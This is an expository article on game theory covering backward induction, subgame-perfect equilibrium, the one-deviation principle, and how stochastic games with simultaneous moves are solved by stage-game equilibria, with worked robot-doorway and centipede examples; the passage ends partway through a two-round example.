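# Backward induction, subgame-perfect equilibrium, and when the solution of a shortened game holds in the infinite game

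## Games played in steps, and what counts as an equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. In some games everyone chooses once, at the same time. Many more are played in steps, where one player moves, another sees the move and responds, and chance may play a role in between. When such a game has a last move, the standard way to solve it is backward induction, which settles the last decisions first and works back to the first one. When a game has no last move, a common practice is to cut it off after some number of steps, solve the shortened version by backward induction (a computation called value iteration), and use the resulting strategies in the original game. This works in some cases but fails badly in others, and telling them apart requires a number of terms.

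Game theorists usually draw a game in steps as a tree that starts at the top. Each fork is one player's turn, each branch is an action, and every path ends at a leaf that lists a payoff for each player. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines the same kind of game by its players, the set of complete sequences of actions, a rule that assigns a player to every unfinished sequence, and each player's preferences over the complete sequences.

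A strategy is a complete plan for one player, with an action for every point in the game where it is that player's turn, even points that the player's own earlier actions rule out. In one of Osborne's examples, player 1 opens with C or D. D ends the game, while C gives the move to player 2, who can end the game with F or return the move with E, after which player 1 picks G or H. Player 1 therefore has four strategies: CG, CH, DG and DH. DG includes G even though a player who opens with D never gets to choose between G and H. Osborne interprets this G as what player 1 would do after playing C by mistake.

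A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, if no player gains by changing only their own strategy. This requirement is weak enough to allow outcomes that are bad for everyone. Mäler gave trade wars as an example in *Award ceremony speech*, which presented the 1994 economics prize to Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

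### The entry game

A firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent either fights, and each firm gets −1, or accommodates, and each gets 1. Levin (2002) works through this game in the lecture notes *Extensive Form Games*, first by converting the game tree into a table. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell.

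| | Incumbent's plan: fight | Incumbent's plan: accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant enters | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Two cells pass the Nash test without any randomising. One is enter and accommodate: the entrant would drop from 1 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent would drop from 1 to −1 by fighting. The other is stay out and fight. Here the entrant would drop from 0 to −1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans, because nobody ever calls on it to carry the plan out. (There are mixed versions too. If the incumbent fights with probability p, entering is worth 1 − 2p to the entrant, so staying out is a best reply whenever p is at least 1/2.)

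The equilibrium in which the entrant stays out depends on a threat to fight that the incumbent would not carry out. A subgame is a part of the game that is a game in its own right, such as what remains after the entrant has entered, and the whole game counts as one too. In the subgame after entry, only the incumbent moves. It gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating, so fighting is not an equilibrium there. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the entry game, only the profile in which the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates qualifies.

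Osborne gives a short argument that a Nash equilibrium can prescribe suboptimal play only off the path of play. Suppose you follow an equilibrium strategy, make your first move, and then find that switching to another plan would give you a higher payoff. You could have adopted that plan from the start, with the same first move, and done better overall, so your original strategy was not a best reply. Subgame perfection therefore adds a requirement only in subgames that play does not reach.

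Ruling out the threat also depends on the incumbent being free to change its mind. If it could commit in advance to fighting, the entrant would stay out and the incumbent would get its payoff of 2. The result can also change when payoffs tie. In a variant of Osborne's, the incumbent gets the same payoff from fighting as from giving way, and both equilibria are subgame perfect.

The requirement comes from Selten, a German economist who ran some of the early laboratory experiments on markets. In *Reinhard Selten*, an autobiographical note, he recalled that an experimental game about a market with few sellers and slow-moving demand had proved too hard to analyse, so he solved a simplified version and found what seemed a natural equilibrium. The game had many other equilibria, and he defined subgame perfection to describe what distinguished his. He published the definition in 1965 and did not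 suspect that people would cite the paper almost exclusively for it.

Selten was soon dissatisfied with his 1965 definition. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he acknowledged that it leaves some difficulties about unreached parts of a game unresolved. A subgame has to begin at a point where the player about to move knows exactly what has happened. A game with hidden moves can therefore have unreached parts that contain no subgame, and the 1965 requirement does not apply to them. Selten gave the name "perfect" to a stricter notion, now often called trembling-hand perfection, and renamed the old one "subgame perfect". He also pointed out that the flattened form of a game does not reveal subgame perfection, as the entry table illustrates. Two firms choosing simultaneously could have exactly the same table, and in that game the equilibrium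 of staying out and fighting would be subgame perfect, since no subgame follows entry.

### Chance, simultaneous moves and stochastic games

From here on, the games have no hidden moves of the awkward sort, but they may include simultaneous moves and chance. Selten's Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (1994), sets out a framework with both. At each stage, several players may choose at once, and everyone knows all that happened at earlier stages. An extra "player 0" represents chance and picks its moves with fixed probabilities. Because chance can affect the outcome, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

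When players choose simultaneously, they may need to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who anticipates it, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing each option with probability 1/3. A strategy therefore assigns to each situation a probability distribution over actions, which may put probability 1 on a single action.

A stochastic game puts these pieces together and lets play go round in circles. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. It consists of

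- a set of states;
- for each state, the actions available to each player;
- for each state and each joint action (one action per player), the probabilities of the possible next states;
- rewards, which players collect according to the state and the joint action.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues build software that computes strategies for such games. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) includes an example that we will use throughout. Two robots move at the same time over a square grid, each trying to reach its own goal, and a move may not go as intended. A state is the pair of positions, so a three-by-three grid has 9 × 9 = 81 states. A joint action is a pair of directions. Suppose each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the other robot's, and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. If both robots try to move, both succeed with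 probability 0.81, exactly one succeeds with probability 0.18, and both fail with probability 0.01. Rewards can count whatever the designer cares about, such as steps taken or collisions.

Some familiar models are special cases. If only one player has a choice in each state, the game is turn-based. If the same player has all the choices, it is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent planning under uncertainty. Unlike the entry game, the robots' game can last for ever, because the robots can return to the same pair of cells again and again. This matters for backward induction because, as Osborne notes, games with infinitely long histories "have no end from which to start the induction".

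Subgame perfection still makes sense. Kwiatkowska and colleagues require a profile to be a Nash equilibrium from every state. The tree definition requires an equilibrium after every history, and many histories lead to the same pair of cells. The two definitions are equivalent for strategies that depend only on the current state, as long as the past does not change the payoffs still available.

### Scoring a play that never ends

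An infinite play never reaches a final node with a payoff, so the game needs a rule for turning an infinite sequence of rewards into one number. Four such rules recur in the literature, and *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025) defines close versions of all four.

The discounted sum multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The total reward until a target adds the rewards without discounting until play enters a chosen set of states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues assign an infinite total to a play that never gets there, which suits quantities to be minimized, such as time or energy. The probability of reaching a target is the expected value of a score that is 1 if play ever enters the target and 0 if it never does. The long-run average is the limit of the mean reward over the first n steps as n grows without bound.

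We can compare all of them on the same three plays: a robot reaches its goal after 5 steps and stays there, reaches it after 50 steps and stays there, or never reaches it. Let γ be 0.9.

| Score | Arrives after 5 steps | Arrives after 50 steps | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum (reward 1 on arrival) | 0.59 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Total until target (1 per step, a cost) | 5 | 50 | infinite |
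| Reaching the target (1 or 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long-run average (1 per step on the goal) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under discounting, the slow robot does little better than one that never arrives. If only arrival counts, it does exactly as well as the fast one. The long-run average is even more extreme, because no finite stretch of play affects it. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) illustrates this with a solar plant that makes hydrogen. Caring only about the average in the limit is a bold assumption when uncertainty grows with time, and the plant's owner may prefer a decent output soon, a preference that discounting expresses.

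The running average may also fail to converge. Suppose a play pays 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, doubling each time. The average then keeps swinging between values near 2/3 and values near 1/3, so authors use either its upper limit or its lower limit. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) traces much of the difficulty of finding good strategies under this score to its lack of a natural horizon, because players still have to weigh present against future reward with nothing to indicate how far ahead they should look.

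Each score also has a version with a deadline. An objective such as "Reach the goal within 10 steps without crashing" depends only on the first ten steps, so a game with such objectives is effectively finite.

### Values, near-equilibria and the shape of a strategy

If the second robot's only goal is instead to keep the first from arriving, the game is zero-sum, because whatever one gains the other loses. The first robot looks for the highest probability of arrival that it can guarantee whatever the second does, and the second looks for the lowest probability to which it can hold the first. These two probabilities are often equal, and the number they share is then called the value of the game. They are equal for all the objectives that Kwiatkowska and colleagues treat. In their example of rock-paper-scissors with replays after a draw, the value of each player's probability of being the first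 to win is 1/2.

When each robot has its own goal again, the game no longer has a single value, because different equilibria can give different payoffs or reach the same payoffs through different strategies. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two users of a shared wireless channel, each with enough energy for one transmission. In one equilibrium the first user waits for the second, and in another the second waits for the first. Both messages get through with certainty in either equilibrium, but the users need to play the same one.

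For several objectives without a deadline, nobody knew in 2020 whether an exact equilibrium always exists, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues fall back on the ε-equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The subgame-perfect version requires this from every state. With arrival probabilities as payoffs and ε = 0.01, neither robot could improve its chance of arriving by more than one percentage point. Long-run averages remain harder, and according to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), it is still an open problem whether games with three or more players always have payoffs that near-equilibria can sustain uniformly, meaning in every sufficiently long game.

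A player's strategy may depend on the whole history of play. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, so a robot's stationary strategy on the small grid is a table with 81 entries. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) reports that Fink and Takahashi proved that every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, whatever the discount factor. A time-indexed plan may prescribe different actions in the same state at different times, so for ten steps on the small grid it needs up to 810 entries. Such plans are natural when there is a deadline. With eight steps left, a robot may sensibly wait for the other to clear a narrow passage, but with two steps left it may have to risk going through without waiting.

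A computer also produces time-indexed plans when it solves a game backwards from the end. The software of Kwiatkowska and colleagues solves for objectives with a deadline exactly, by backward induction, and for those without one approximately, by value iteration. Suppose a computer has found an equilibrium of the robots' game cut off after 100 steps. The real robots will still be on the grid at step 101, where the plan has run out, and a deviation that gained nothing in the truncated game may benefit a robot when play continues. In what sense, if any, do the computed strategies form an equilibrium of the game the designers intended?

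## Solving a finite game from the last move backwards

Backward induction is exact when a game actually ends. Its simplest setting is a finite game of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The entry game and chess are both examples. Such a game may also include chance events, as long as everyone knows their probabilities.

Backward induction works through the game tree from the leaves up and gives each node a value, which is a list with one expected payoff for each player.

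1. At a leaf, the value is the list of payoffs written there.
2. At a chance node, the value is the average of the values directly below, weighted by their probabilities.
3. At a node where a player moves, that player picks the branch whose value is highest in the player's own entry. The node takes over the whole list from that branch, including the other players' entries.

Let V(h) be the value of node h, V(h, a) the value of the node that action a leads to, and f(a) the probability of a chance outcome a. At a chance node, V(h) = Σ f(a) V(h, a). At a node of player i, the chosen action s(h) maximizes the i-th entry of V(h, a), and V(h) = V(h, s(h)). A node's value depends on the values of the nodes directly below it, so the calculation starts just above the leaves and ends at the top. Each player's strategy consists of the actions s(h) chosen at that player's nodes.

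A game differs from one person's planning problem in the third step. The player who moves cares only about their own entry in the list, but we also have to carry the other entries up the tree because a different player will need them at the next node.

### A tree with four moves

Two players alternate for up to four moves, starting with player 1. At each move, the player whose turn it is can take, which ends the game, or pass. Taking at moves 1 to 4 gives payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4), with player 1's payoff first. If player 2 passes at move 4, the game ends with payoffs of (4, 3).

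At the fourth move, player 2 gets 4 from taking and 3 from passing, so player 2 takes and the node is worth (2, 4). At the third move, player 1 gets 3 from taking and 2 from passing, so player 1 takes and the node is worth (3, 1). At the second move, player 2 gets 2 from taking and 1 from passing, and takes. At the first move, player 1 gets 1 from taking and 0 from passing, so player 1 takes and the game ends at (1, 0), although both players would have preferred either of the last two endings, (2, 4) and (4, 3).

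Now suppose that a pass at the third move ends the game at (5, 5) with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to the fourth move as before. Player 2 still takes at the fourth move, so passing at the third gives expected payoffs of (3.5, 4.5), the average of (5, 5) and (2, 4). Player 1 prefers 3.5 to the 3 from taking, and passes. At the second move, player 2 compares 2 from taking with 4.5 from passing, and at the first move, player 1 compares 1 with 3.5, so both pass.

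| Move | Mover | Taking gives | Passing is worth, without chance | Choice | Passing is worth, with chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Player 2 | (2, 4) | (4, 3) | take | (4, 3) | take |
| 3 | Player 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 4) | take | (3.5, 4.5) | pass |
| 2 | Player 2 | (0, 2) | (3, 1) | take | (3.5, 4.5) | pass |
| 1 | Player 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | take | (3.5, 4.5) | pass |

Half the time player 1 ends up with 2 and would have done better taking 3 at the third move. Passing is still the right choice, because player 1 has to decide before chance moves and the average payoff from passing is higher than 3. If the probability of ending at (5, 5) is p instead of 1/2, passing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p to player 1, which is more than 3 only when p is above 1/3. A small change in p that crosses 1/3 switches the choices at all of the first three moves.

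Changing one payoff at the end of the game can affect the solution just as much. If a pass at the fourth move in the tree without chance gives (4, 5) instead of (4, 3), player 2 passes there. Player 1 then prefers 4 to 3 at the third move, and everybody passes from the start.

In Selten's chain-store game, published in 1978, the decision in the last city determines play in every earlier one. A chain store has branches in K cities, and in each city in turn one local rival decides whether to compete. In Osborne's version, if the rival stays out, the store earns 5 in that city and the rival earns 1. If the rival enters, both get 0 if the store fights and 2 if it cooperates. In the last city the store has no later rivals to deter, so it cooperates, and the rival enters. In the city before that, fighting cannot change what will happen in the last one, so the store again cooperates and the rival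 enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier city, back to the first. With 20 cities the store earns 40, whereas it would have earned 100 if every rival had stayed out. This result depends on there being a last city. When an analyst shortens an infinite game, the last step exists only because of the shortening, and backward induction carries its effect back to earlier moves in the same way.

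### Why the result is subgame perfect

Checking subgame perfection directly would mean comparing complete plans in every subgame. In a 100-move version of the tree, each player would have 50 turns and therefore 2⁵⁰ plans, about 10¹⁵. Backward induction instead compares only the actions available at each node, with everyone's later choices, including the mover's own, already fixed.

It isn't obvious that checking one choice at a time is enough for subgame perfection. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, consider a player who moves at one node and again further down. Backward induction fixes the later choice first, then checks only whether changing the earlier one would help. The player might gain only by changing both.

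In finite games that cannot happen, because of the one-deviation principle. Under this principle, a profile is subgame perfect if and only if no player, at any node where that player moves, can gain in the subgame starting there by changing only the action at that node. The mathematician David Blackwell formulated the idea in 1965 for problems with a single decision maker. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* explains that it carries over to games because each player faces an ordinary maximization problem once the other players' strategies are fixed.

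One direction is immediate, because if a single change helps somewhere, the profile is not an equilibrium in the subgame starting there. Osborne gives a short proof of the other direction by contradiction, which also works with chance moves, as follows.

Suppose no single change helps anywhere, but some player can still gain in some subgame by switching to another plan. Among all the plans that gain in that subgame, choose one that differs from the original at the fewest nodes. The game is finite, so there is such a plan. Among the nodes where it differs, pick one with no other changed node below it, and call it h. From h onwards, the new plan differs from the original only in its very first action, and by assumption a change like that does not help. So put the original action back at h. Plays that never reach h are unaffected. If play reaches h with probability π, the player's expected payoff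 changes by π times the difference between the original continuation and the altered one, and that difference is zero or positive. The restored plan is therefore at least as good as the plan we chose, so it still beats the original, but it differs from the original at one node fewer. That contradicts the choice of a plan with the fewest changes. (If there was only one change to begin with, the restored plan is the original itself, which cannot beat itself.)

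Backward induction picks, at every node, an action that is best for the mover given what follows. No player can therefore gain by changing the action at a single node, so by the one-shot deviation principle the strategy profile is subgame perfect. Since the procedure always finishes on a finite tree, every finite game of perfect information has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. This is Kuhn's theorem, named after the mathematician Harold Kuhn. The proof of the one-shot deviation principle relies on finding a node where a deviation changes the action but changes nothing later. An infinite game may have no such node, so the principle holds for infinite games only under extra conditions.

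The principle also makes it quick to check whether a profile is subgame perfect. In the version of the tree with the chance move, the profile in which both players take at every turn is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 gets 1 by taking at once and 0 by passing, and player 2 never gets to move. Four comparisons, one per node, are enough to show that it is not subgame perfect. Switching from taking to passing does not help the player who moves at the first, second or fourth node, but at the third, player 1 would raise their payoff from 3 to 3.5 by passing.

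### Ties

When two actions give the mover the same payoff, the procedure can pick either, and the choice may matter a lot to another player. In one of Osborne's examples, two people have to share two identical, indivisible objects. Player 1 proposes a division, and if player 2 rejects it, neither gets anything. Player 2 will accept any proposal that includes at least one object. If player 1 proposes to keep both, player 2 gets nothing either way.

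If player 2 would accept a proposal that gives player 1 both objects, player 1 makes it. If player 2 would reject it, player 1's best proposal is one object each. Both strategy profiles are subgame perfect, but player 1 prefers the first and player 2 prefers the second. The game has nine Nash equilibria without randomizing, and in each of the other seven, player 2 would reject some proposal that offers player 2 at least one object. Player 2 could also randomize when player 1 proposes to keep both objects. If player 2 accepts with probability q, that proposal is worth 2q to player 1, who makes it when q is above 1/2 and proposes an even split when q is below 1/2.

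A single run of backward induction picks one best action at each tie, so it finds one subgame-perfect equilibrium. To find every such equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, the computation has to split at each tie into one run for each best action and carry each run's payoffs up the tree separately. This finds all of them because in a subgame-perfect equilibrium every player's action at every node is a best one given what follows, and the runs cover every way of choosing best actions. Ten independent ties between two actions can already produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategy profiles.

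If no player is indifferent between any two endings, and there are no chance moves, there are no ties and the equilibrium is unique. Osborne also gives a weaker condition, that whenever one player is indifferent between two endings, so is everyone else. Ties can then occur, but all subgame-perfect equilibria give the same payoffs, and combining players' strategies from different equilibria gives another subgame-perfect equilibrium. Chess satisfies this condition because two results that are equally good for White are also equally good for Black, so a position has only one value even if it has dozens of equally good moves.

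In the four-move tree with the chance move, no player gets the same payoff at any two endings, but the chance move can still create a tie. If the probability of ending at (5, 5) is exactly 1/3, passing at the third move gives player 1 an expected payoff of 5/3 + 4/3 = 3, the same as taking. The outcome then depends on how player 1 breaks the tie. If player 1 would take, the game unravels as before and ends at (1, 0). If player 1 would pass, player 2 does better by passing at the second move, and the players' expected payoffs from the start are 3 and 13/3.

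When a game has infinitely many actions, whether backward induction finds an equilibrium can depend on how a tie is broken. Kaminski (2019), in *Generalized Backward Induction*, models an agenda setter who proposes a policy and a legislator who accepts it or keeps the current law. Policies are points on a line, where the setter's ideal is 0 and the legislator's is 2, and the legislator is indifferent between a policy of 1 and the current law. If the legislator accepts 1, the setter proposes it. If the legislator rejects 1 but accepts anything slightly larger, the setter has no best proposal, because for any policy above 1 that would pass, a smaller one would pass too. Kaminski's procedure keeps both versions of the legislator's strategy until the setter's turn, then discards the one that leaves the setter without a best choice. A program that broke the tie by rejecting 1 would miss the game's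 equilibrium.

### What it costs

Backward induction processes each branch of the tree once. At a decision node it compares one number per branch, and at a chance node it multiplies and adds one number per branch for each player. The total work is therefore at most proportional to the number of branches times the number of players. A program that goes down one path at a time needs little working memory, since it can discard the values below a node once it has solved that node. Storing the strategies still takes an entry for each decision node.

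Backward induction becomes difficult when the game tree is large. With ten actions at every turn, ten turns give 10¹⁰ leaves. The chain-store game has three possible results in each city, so with 20 cities it has 3²⁰ leaves, about 3.5 billion. Yet it takes only a few lines to solve by hand, because every history that leads to the last city leaves the same decision there. The store's earlier earnings add the same amount to each of its options, so they cannot change which is best.

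In an example from Kaminski, Alice picks a whole number from 1 to 10, Bob picks one that is larger than hers by at most 10, and they go on alternating until one of them wins by picking 100 or more. There are 512 ways to get to 10 and about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to get to 99, so nobody could go through the tree node by node. But from any number between 90 and 99, the player to move can win at once. Whoever picks 89 wins, because the opponent then has to pick a number in that range. From any number between 79 and 88 the right move is 89, so whoever picks 78 also wins. The winning numbers continue down in steps of 11 to 1, so Alice wins by starting with 1. Solving the game takes one small calculation for each number below 100, because the rest of the game depends only on the current number and whose turn it is.

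When backward induction replaces a whole subgame with payoffs, those payoffs have to come from a subgame-perfect equilibrium of that subgame. Kaminski makes this correction to a textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, which describes the method as replacing any subgame with one of its Nash-equilibrium payoffs. In the four-move tree with the chance move at probability 1/2, the last three moves form a subgame. It has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (0, 2), in which player 2 takes at once because player 1 plans to take at the next turn. If (0, 2) replaces the subgame, player 1 takes at the start. But player 1's plan to take at the third move is an empty threat, like the incumbent's in the entry game, because taking there yields 3 instead of 3.5. The subgame-perfect payoffs of the subgame are (3.5, 4.5), and with those player 1 passes at the start.

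### Where the method came from

Many textbooks credit backward induction to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found no backward induction in it.

Zermelo assumed that chess has finitely many positions but allowed play to go on forever, counting an endless game as a draw. He wanted to know what it means, mathematically, for a player to be in a winning position, and how many moves that player needs to win. To answer the first question, he considered sets of possible continuations from a given position. White can force a win within r moves exactly when there is a non-empty set of continuations that all end in a white win within r moves and that includes a reply to every alternative move Black could make along the way. If no such set exists for any r, there may still be a set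 that lets White avoid losing forever, in which case the position is a draw. If there is no set of either kind, Black can force a win.

Zermelo claimed that a player who can force a win never needs more moves than there are positions. He argued that if a win took longer, some position would come up twice, and the winner could have played the first time as they did the second and won sooner. In 1927 Dénes König pointed out a gap in this argument, which assumed that the opponent would also reply the same way both times. Zermelo supplied a different proof in an appendix to König's paper. László Kalmár then repaired the original argument in a paper of 1928–29, for games with infinitely many positions and infinitely many possible moves from each.

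Kalmár described one player's winning positions as the smallest set with two properties. A position belongs to the set if the player is to move and can reach a position in the set, and also if the opponent is to move and every move leads into the set. In a game with finitely many positions, one could compute this set backwards from the checkmates, one move at a time. Kalmár instead showed that the positions from which a player can win without repeating any position have the same two properties, so they must include all the winning positions. He also clearly stated what people now call Zermelo's theorem, that every position is a win for one side or a draw. A chronology of game theory hosted by UCLA (2017) credits him with the theorem's first proof.

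According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), though Kaminski finds the reasoning already implicit in Heinrich von Stackelberg's earlier model of a firm that moves before its competitor. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the method for two players with opposed interests. In the early 1950s, Kuhn extended the result to any finite game of perfect information, whatever the players' interests. His 1953 paper was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with induction, which may be how the method came to be misattributed to Zermelo. Kuhn could state the result only for Nash equilibria. In 1965, Selten defined and named the stronger property that the computed strategies have, now called subgame perfection.

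Kuhn's theorem applies to chess under any rules that force the game to end, such as an automatic draw when a position occurs for the third time. If a repetition only entitles a player to claim a draw, the game can go on forever and the theorem does not apply. When it does apply, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw, but the theorem does not show which of these is true. Zermelo remarked that chess would lose the character of a game if someone found out.

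### Do people reason this way?

The four-move tree is a short centipede game, a type that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), McKelvey and Palfrey had people play such games for money. The first player took on the first move in only 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games with high payoffs, according to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*.

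Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that the backward-induction outcome follows if everyone knows that the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Critics such as Binmore and Philip Reny question what follows after a surprise, since a player who sees the other pass has evidence against the assumption that is supposed to guide the reply. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, answered that in this game the assumption need cover only moves that play reaches. If some later move were the last that play could reach, the player who moved just before it would have done better to take instead of passing.

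This dispute is about how people behave and what they should believe about each other. Backward induction computes a subgame-perfect equilibrium without settling either question, and an engineer who programs both players can make them follow it.

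## Simultaneous moves: solving a small game at every state

The backward induction described so far has one player at each node pick the best branch. This doesn't work when two robots move at the same time, because the best direction for one depends on the direction the other is taking at that moment. Backward induction therefore replaces the single choice with a small one-shot game. For each state and number of steps left, it computes the value of every joint action to each player, finds an equilibrium of that game, and uses the equilibrium payoffs as the state's values when solving the step before.

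The small game is called the stage game. Let Vᵢ(s, n) be player i's expected payoff from state s with n steps left, rᵢ(s, a) the player's reward when the players take joint action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the game then moves to state s′. Player i's entry for joint action a is

Qᵢ(a) = rᵢ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′, n − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An equilibrium of the stage game gives each player an expected payoff, and that payoff becomes Vᵢ(s, n). With no steps left the value is 0. (If the score is a discounted sum, a factor γ goes in front of the sum.) The entries for n steps need only the values for n − 1, so the computation solves every state with one step left, then every state with two, and so on.

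Suppose the two robots are waiting outside a narrow doorway. At every step, each robot either goes or waits. A robot that goes alone gets through with probability 0.9. If both go, they get in each other's way, so robot 1 gets through with probability 0.2, robot 2 does with probability 0.2, and neither does with probability 0.6. A robot earns a reward of 1 for getting through before time runs out, so its expected payoff is its probability of doing so. The table gives the stage games for the state in which both robots are still outside, with robot 1's payoff first.

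| Robot 1, robot 2 | One step left | Two steps left | Three steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| go, go | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.896 |
| go, wait | 0.9, 0 | 0.92, 0.83 | 0.992, 0.974 |
| wait, go | 0, 0.9 | 0.83, 0.92 | 0.983, 0.983 |
| wait, wait | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.92, 0.83 |

With one step left, going is better than waiting whatever the other robot does, so both go and each gets 0.2. The next column uses this value. If both go with two steps left, robot 1 gets through on this step with probability 0.2. With probability 0.2 robot 2 gets through, which leaves robot 1 a clear attempt worth 0.9. With probability 0.6 both are still outside with one step left, which is worth 0.2. The total for robot 1 is 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.5.

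With two steps left, there is an equilibrium in which robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits. Robot 1 would drop from 0.92 to 0.2 by waiting, and robot 2 would drop from 0.83 to 0.5 by going. By symmetry there is another in which robot 2 goes first. (The last column assumes that robot 1 goes first when two steps are left.)

The resulting strategies are subgame perfect for the same reason as before. No player gains by changing only their current choice in any stage game, so by the one-deviation principle no player gains from a longer deviation either. The principle still holds with simultaneous moves because, once the other players' strategies are fixed, a player considering a deviation can treat the others' moves as chance events.

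### Why the strategies need dice and a clock

A stage game may have no equilibrium unless the players randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose there are two doorways, and robot 2 only wants to keep robot 1 out. At each step both robots pick a doorway. If they pick the same one, robot 1 stays outside, and otherwise it gets through with probability 0.9. If robot 1 settles on a doorway, robot 2 does best to pick the same one, and then robot 1 does better to switch. In the only equilibrium, each robot tosses a fair coin to choose, which gives robot 1 a probability of 0.45 of getting through with one step left. With two steps left, picking the same doorway is worth 0.45 to robot 1 and picking different ones is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945. Tossing a fair coin is still the equilibrium, and the value rises to 0.6975.

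Nash proved that every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players can randomise, so the procedure never reaches a state whose game has no equilibrium.

The strategies must also depend on the number of steps left. In the single-doorway game, robot 2 should wait if two steps are left and go if only one is, even though the robots' positions are the same. When the objective has a deadline, Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore store a separate probability distribution over actions for each state and time step.

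The method needs one more bit of memory. Once one robot's result is fixed, what remains is a planning problem in which both players act for the other robot's benefit. A robot that has already arrived loses nothing by either helping or blocking the other, so there may also be an equilibrium in which it blocks. Maximizing the sum of payoffs requires it to help.

### Choosing among several equilibria

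If the players' interests are directly opposed, it doesn't matter which equilibrium the computation finds, because they all have the same value. A linear program finds that value by choosing the mixture of actions with the best worst-case result. In other stage games, equilibria can have different payoffs, and the choice between them affects every earlier step.

With two steps left, the doorway game has three equilibria. Robot 1 goes first, with payoffs (0.92, 0.83); robot 2 goes first, with payoffs (0.83, 0.92); or each robot goes with probability 24/35 (about 0.69), which gives each of them 0.632. Kwiatkowska and colleagues implemented their method in PRISM-games, a model checker (a program that builds every state of a model and checks whether a formally stated property holds). In each stage game, PRISM-games chooses a welfare-best equilibrium, one with the largest sum of payoffs. This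 rules out the randomised equilibrium, but the other two both sum to 1.75. PRISM-games breaks such ties in favour of player 1, so robot 1 goes first.

With three steps left, the equilibria without randomising are (0.992, 0.974), where robot 1 goes first, and (0.983, 0.983), where robot 2 does. The values in each pair sum to 1.966. The tie-break again favours robot 1, and so rejects the equilibrium that treats the robots alike, only because of how they are numbered.

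*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-Based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes a later option that picks the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the players' payoffs. With three steps left at the doorway, it would choose (0.983, 0.983). In other games, this criterion can select an equilibrium with much lower payoffs, because one that is equally bad for everyone has a difference of zero.

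A small change in a game's payoffs can also cause a large change in its welfare-best equilibrium. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) uses an investment game in which three players each have €10 and put none, half or all of it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor f, and the players share it equally. If f is 2, each euro invested returns 67 cents to the investor, so nobody invests and everybody gains 0. If f is 3, each euro returns exactly one euro to the investor, so a player's gain equals what the other two put in. Every combination of investments is then an equilibrium, though the paper lists only two, in which everyone invests nothing or everyone invests everything. The welfare-best equilibrium is for everyone to invest everything, and the gains sum to 60. The only equilibrium at f = 2.99 is for nobody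 to invest, and the gains sum to 0. In a game with many steps, the stage-game entries come from earlier calculations, so a rounding error could have the same effect.

### The best choice at each state and the best equilibrium overall

Taking the welfare-best equilibrium at every state may not lead to the welfare-best equilibrium of the whole game, even in a game with one state and two rounds. In one such game, two players choose at the same time among C, D and P, see what happened, and then choose again. Their payoffs add up over the two rounds.

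| | C | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **P** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Played once, the game has three equilibria: both play D for (3, 3), both play P for (1, 1), or each plays D with probability 1/4 and P with probability 3/4, for an expected payoff of 0.75. Both playing C is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to D and get 5.

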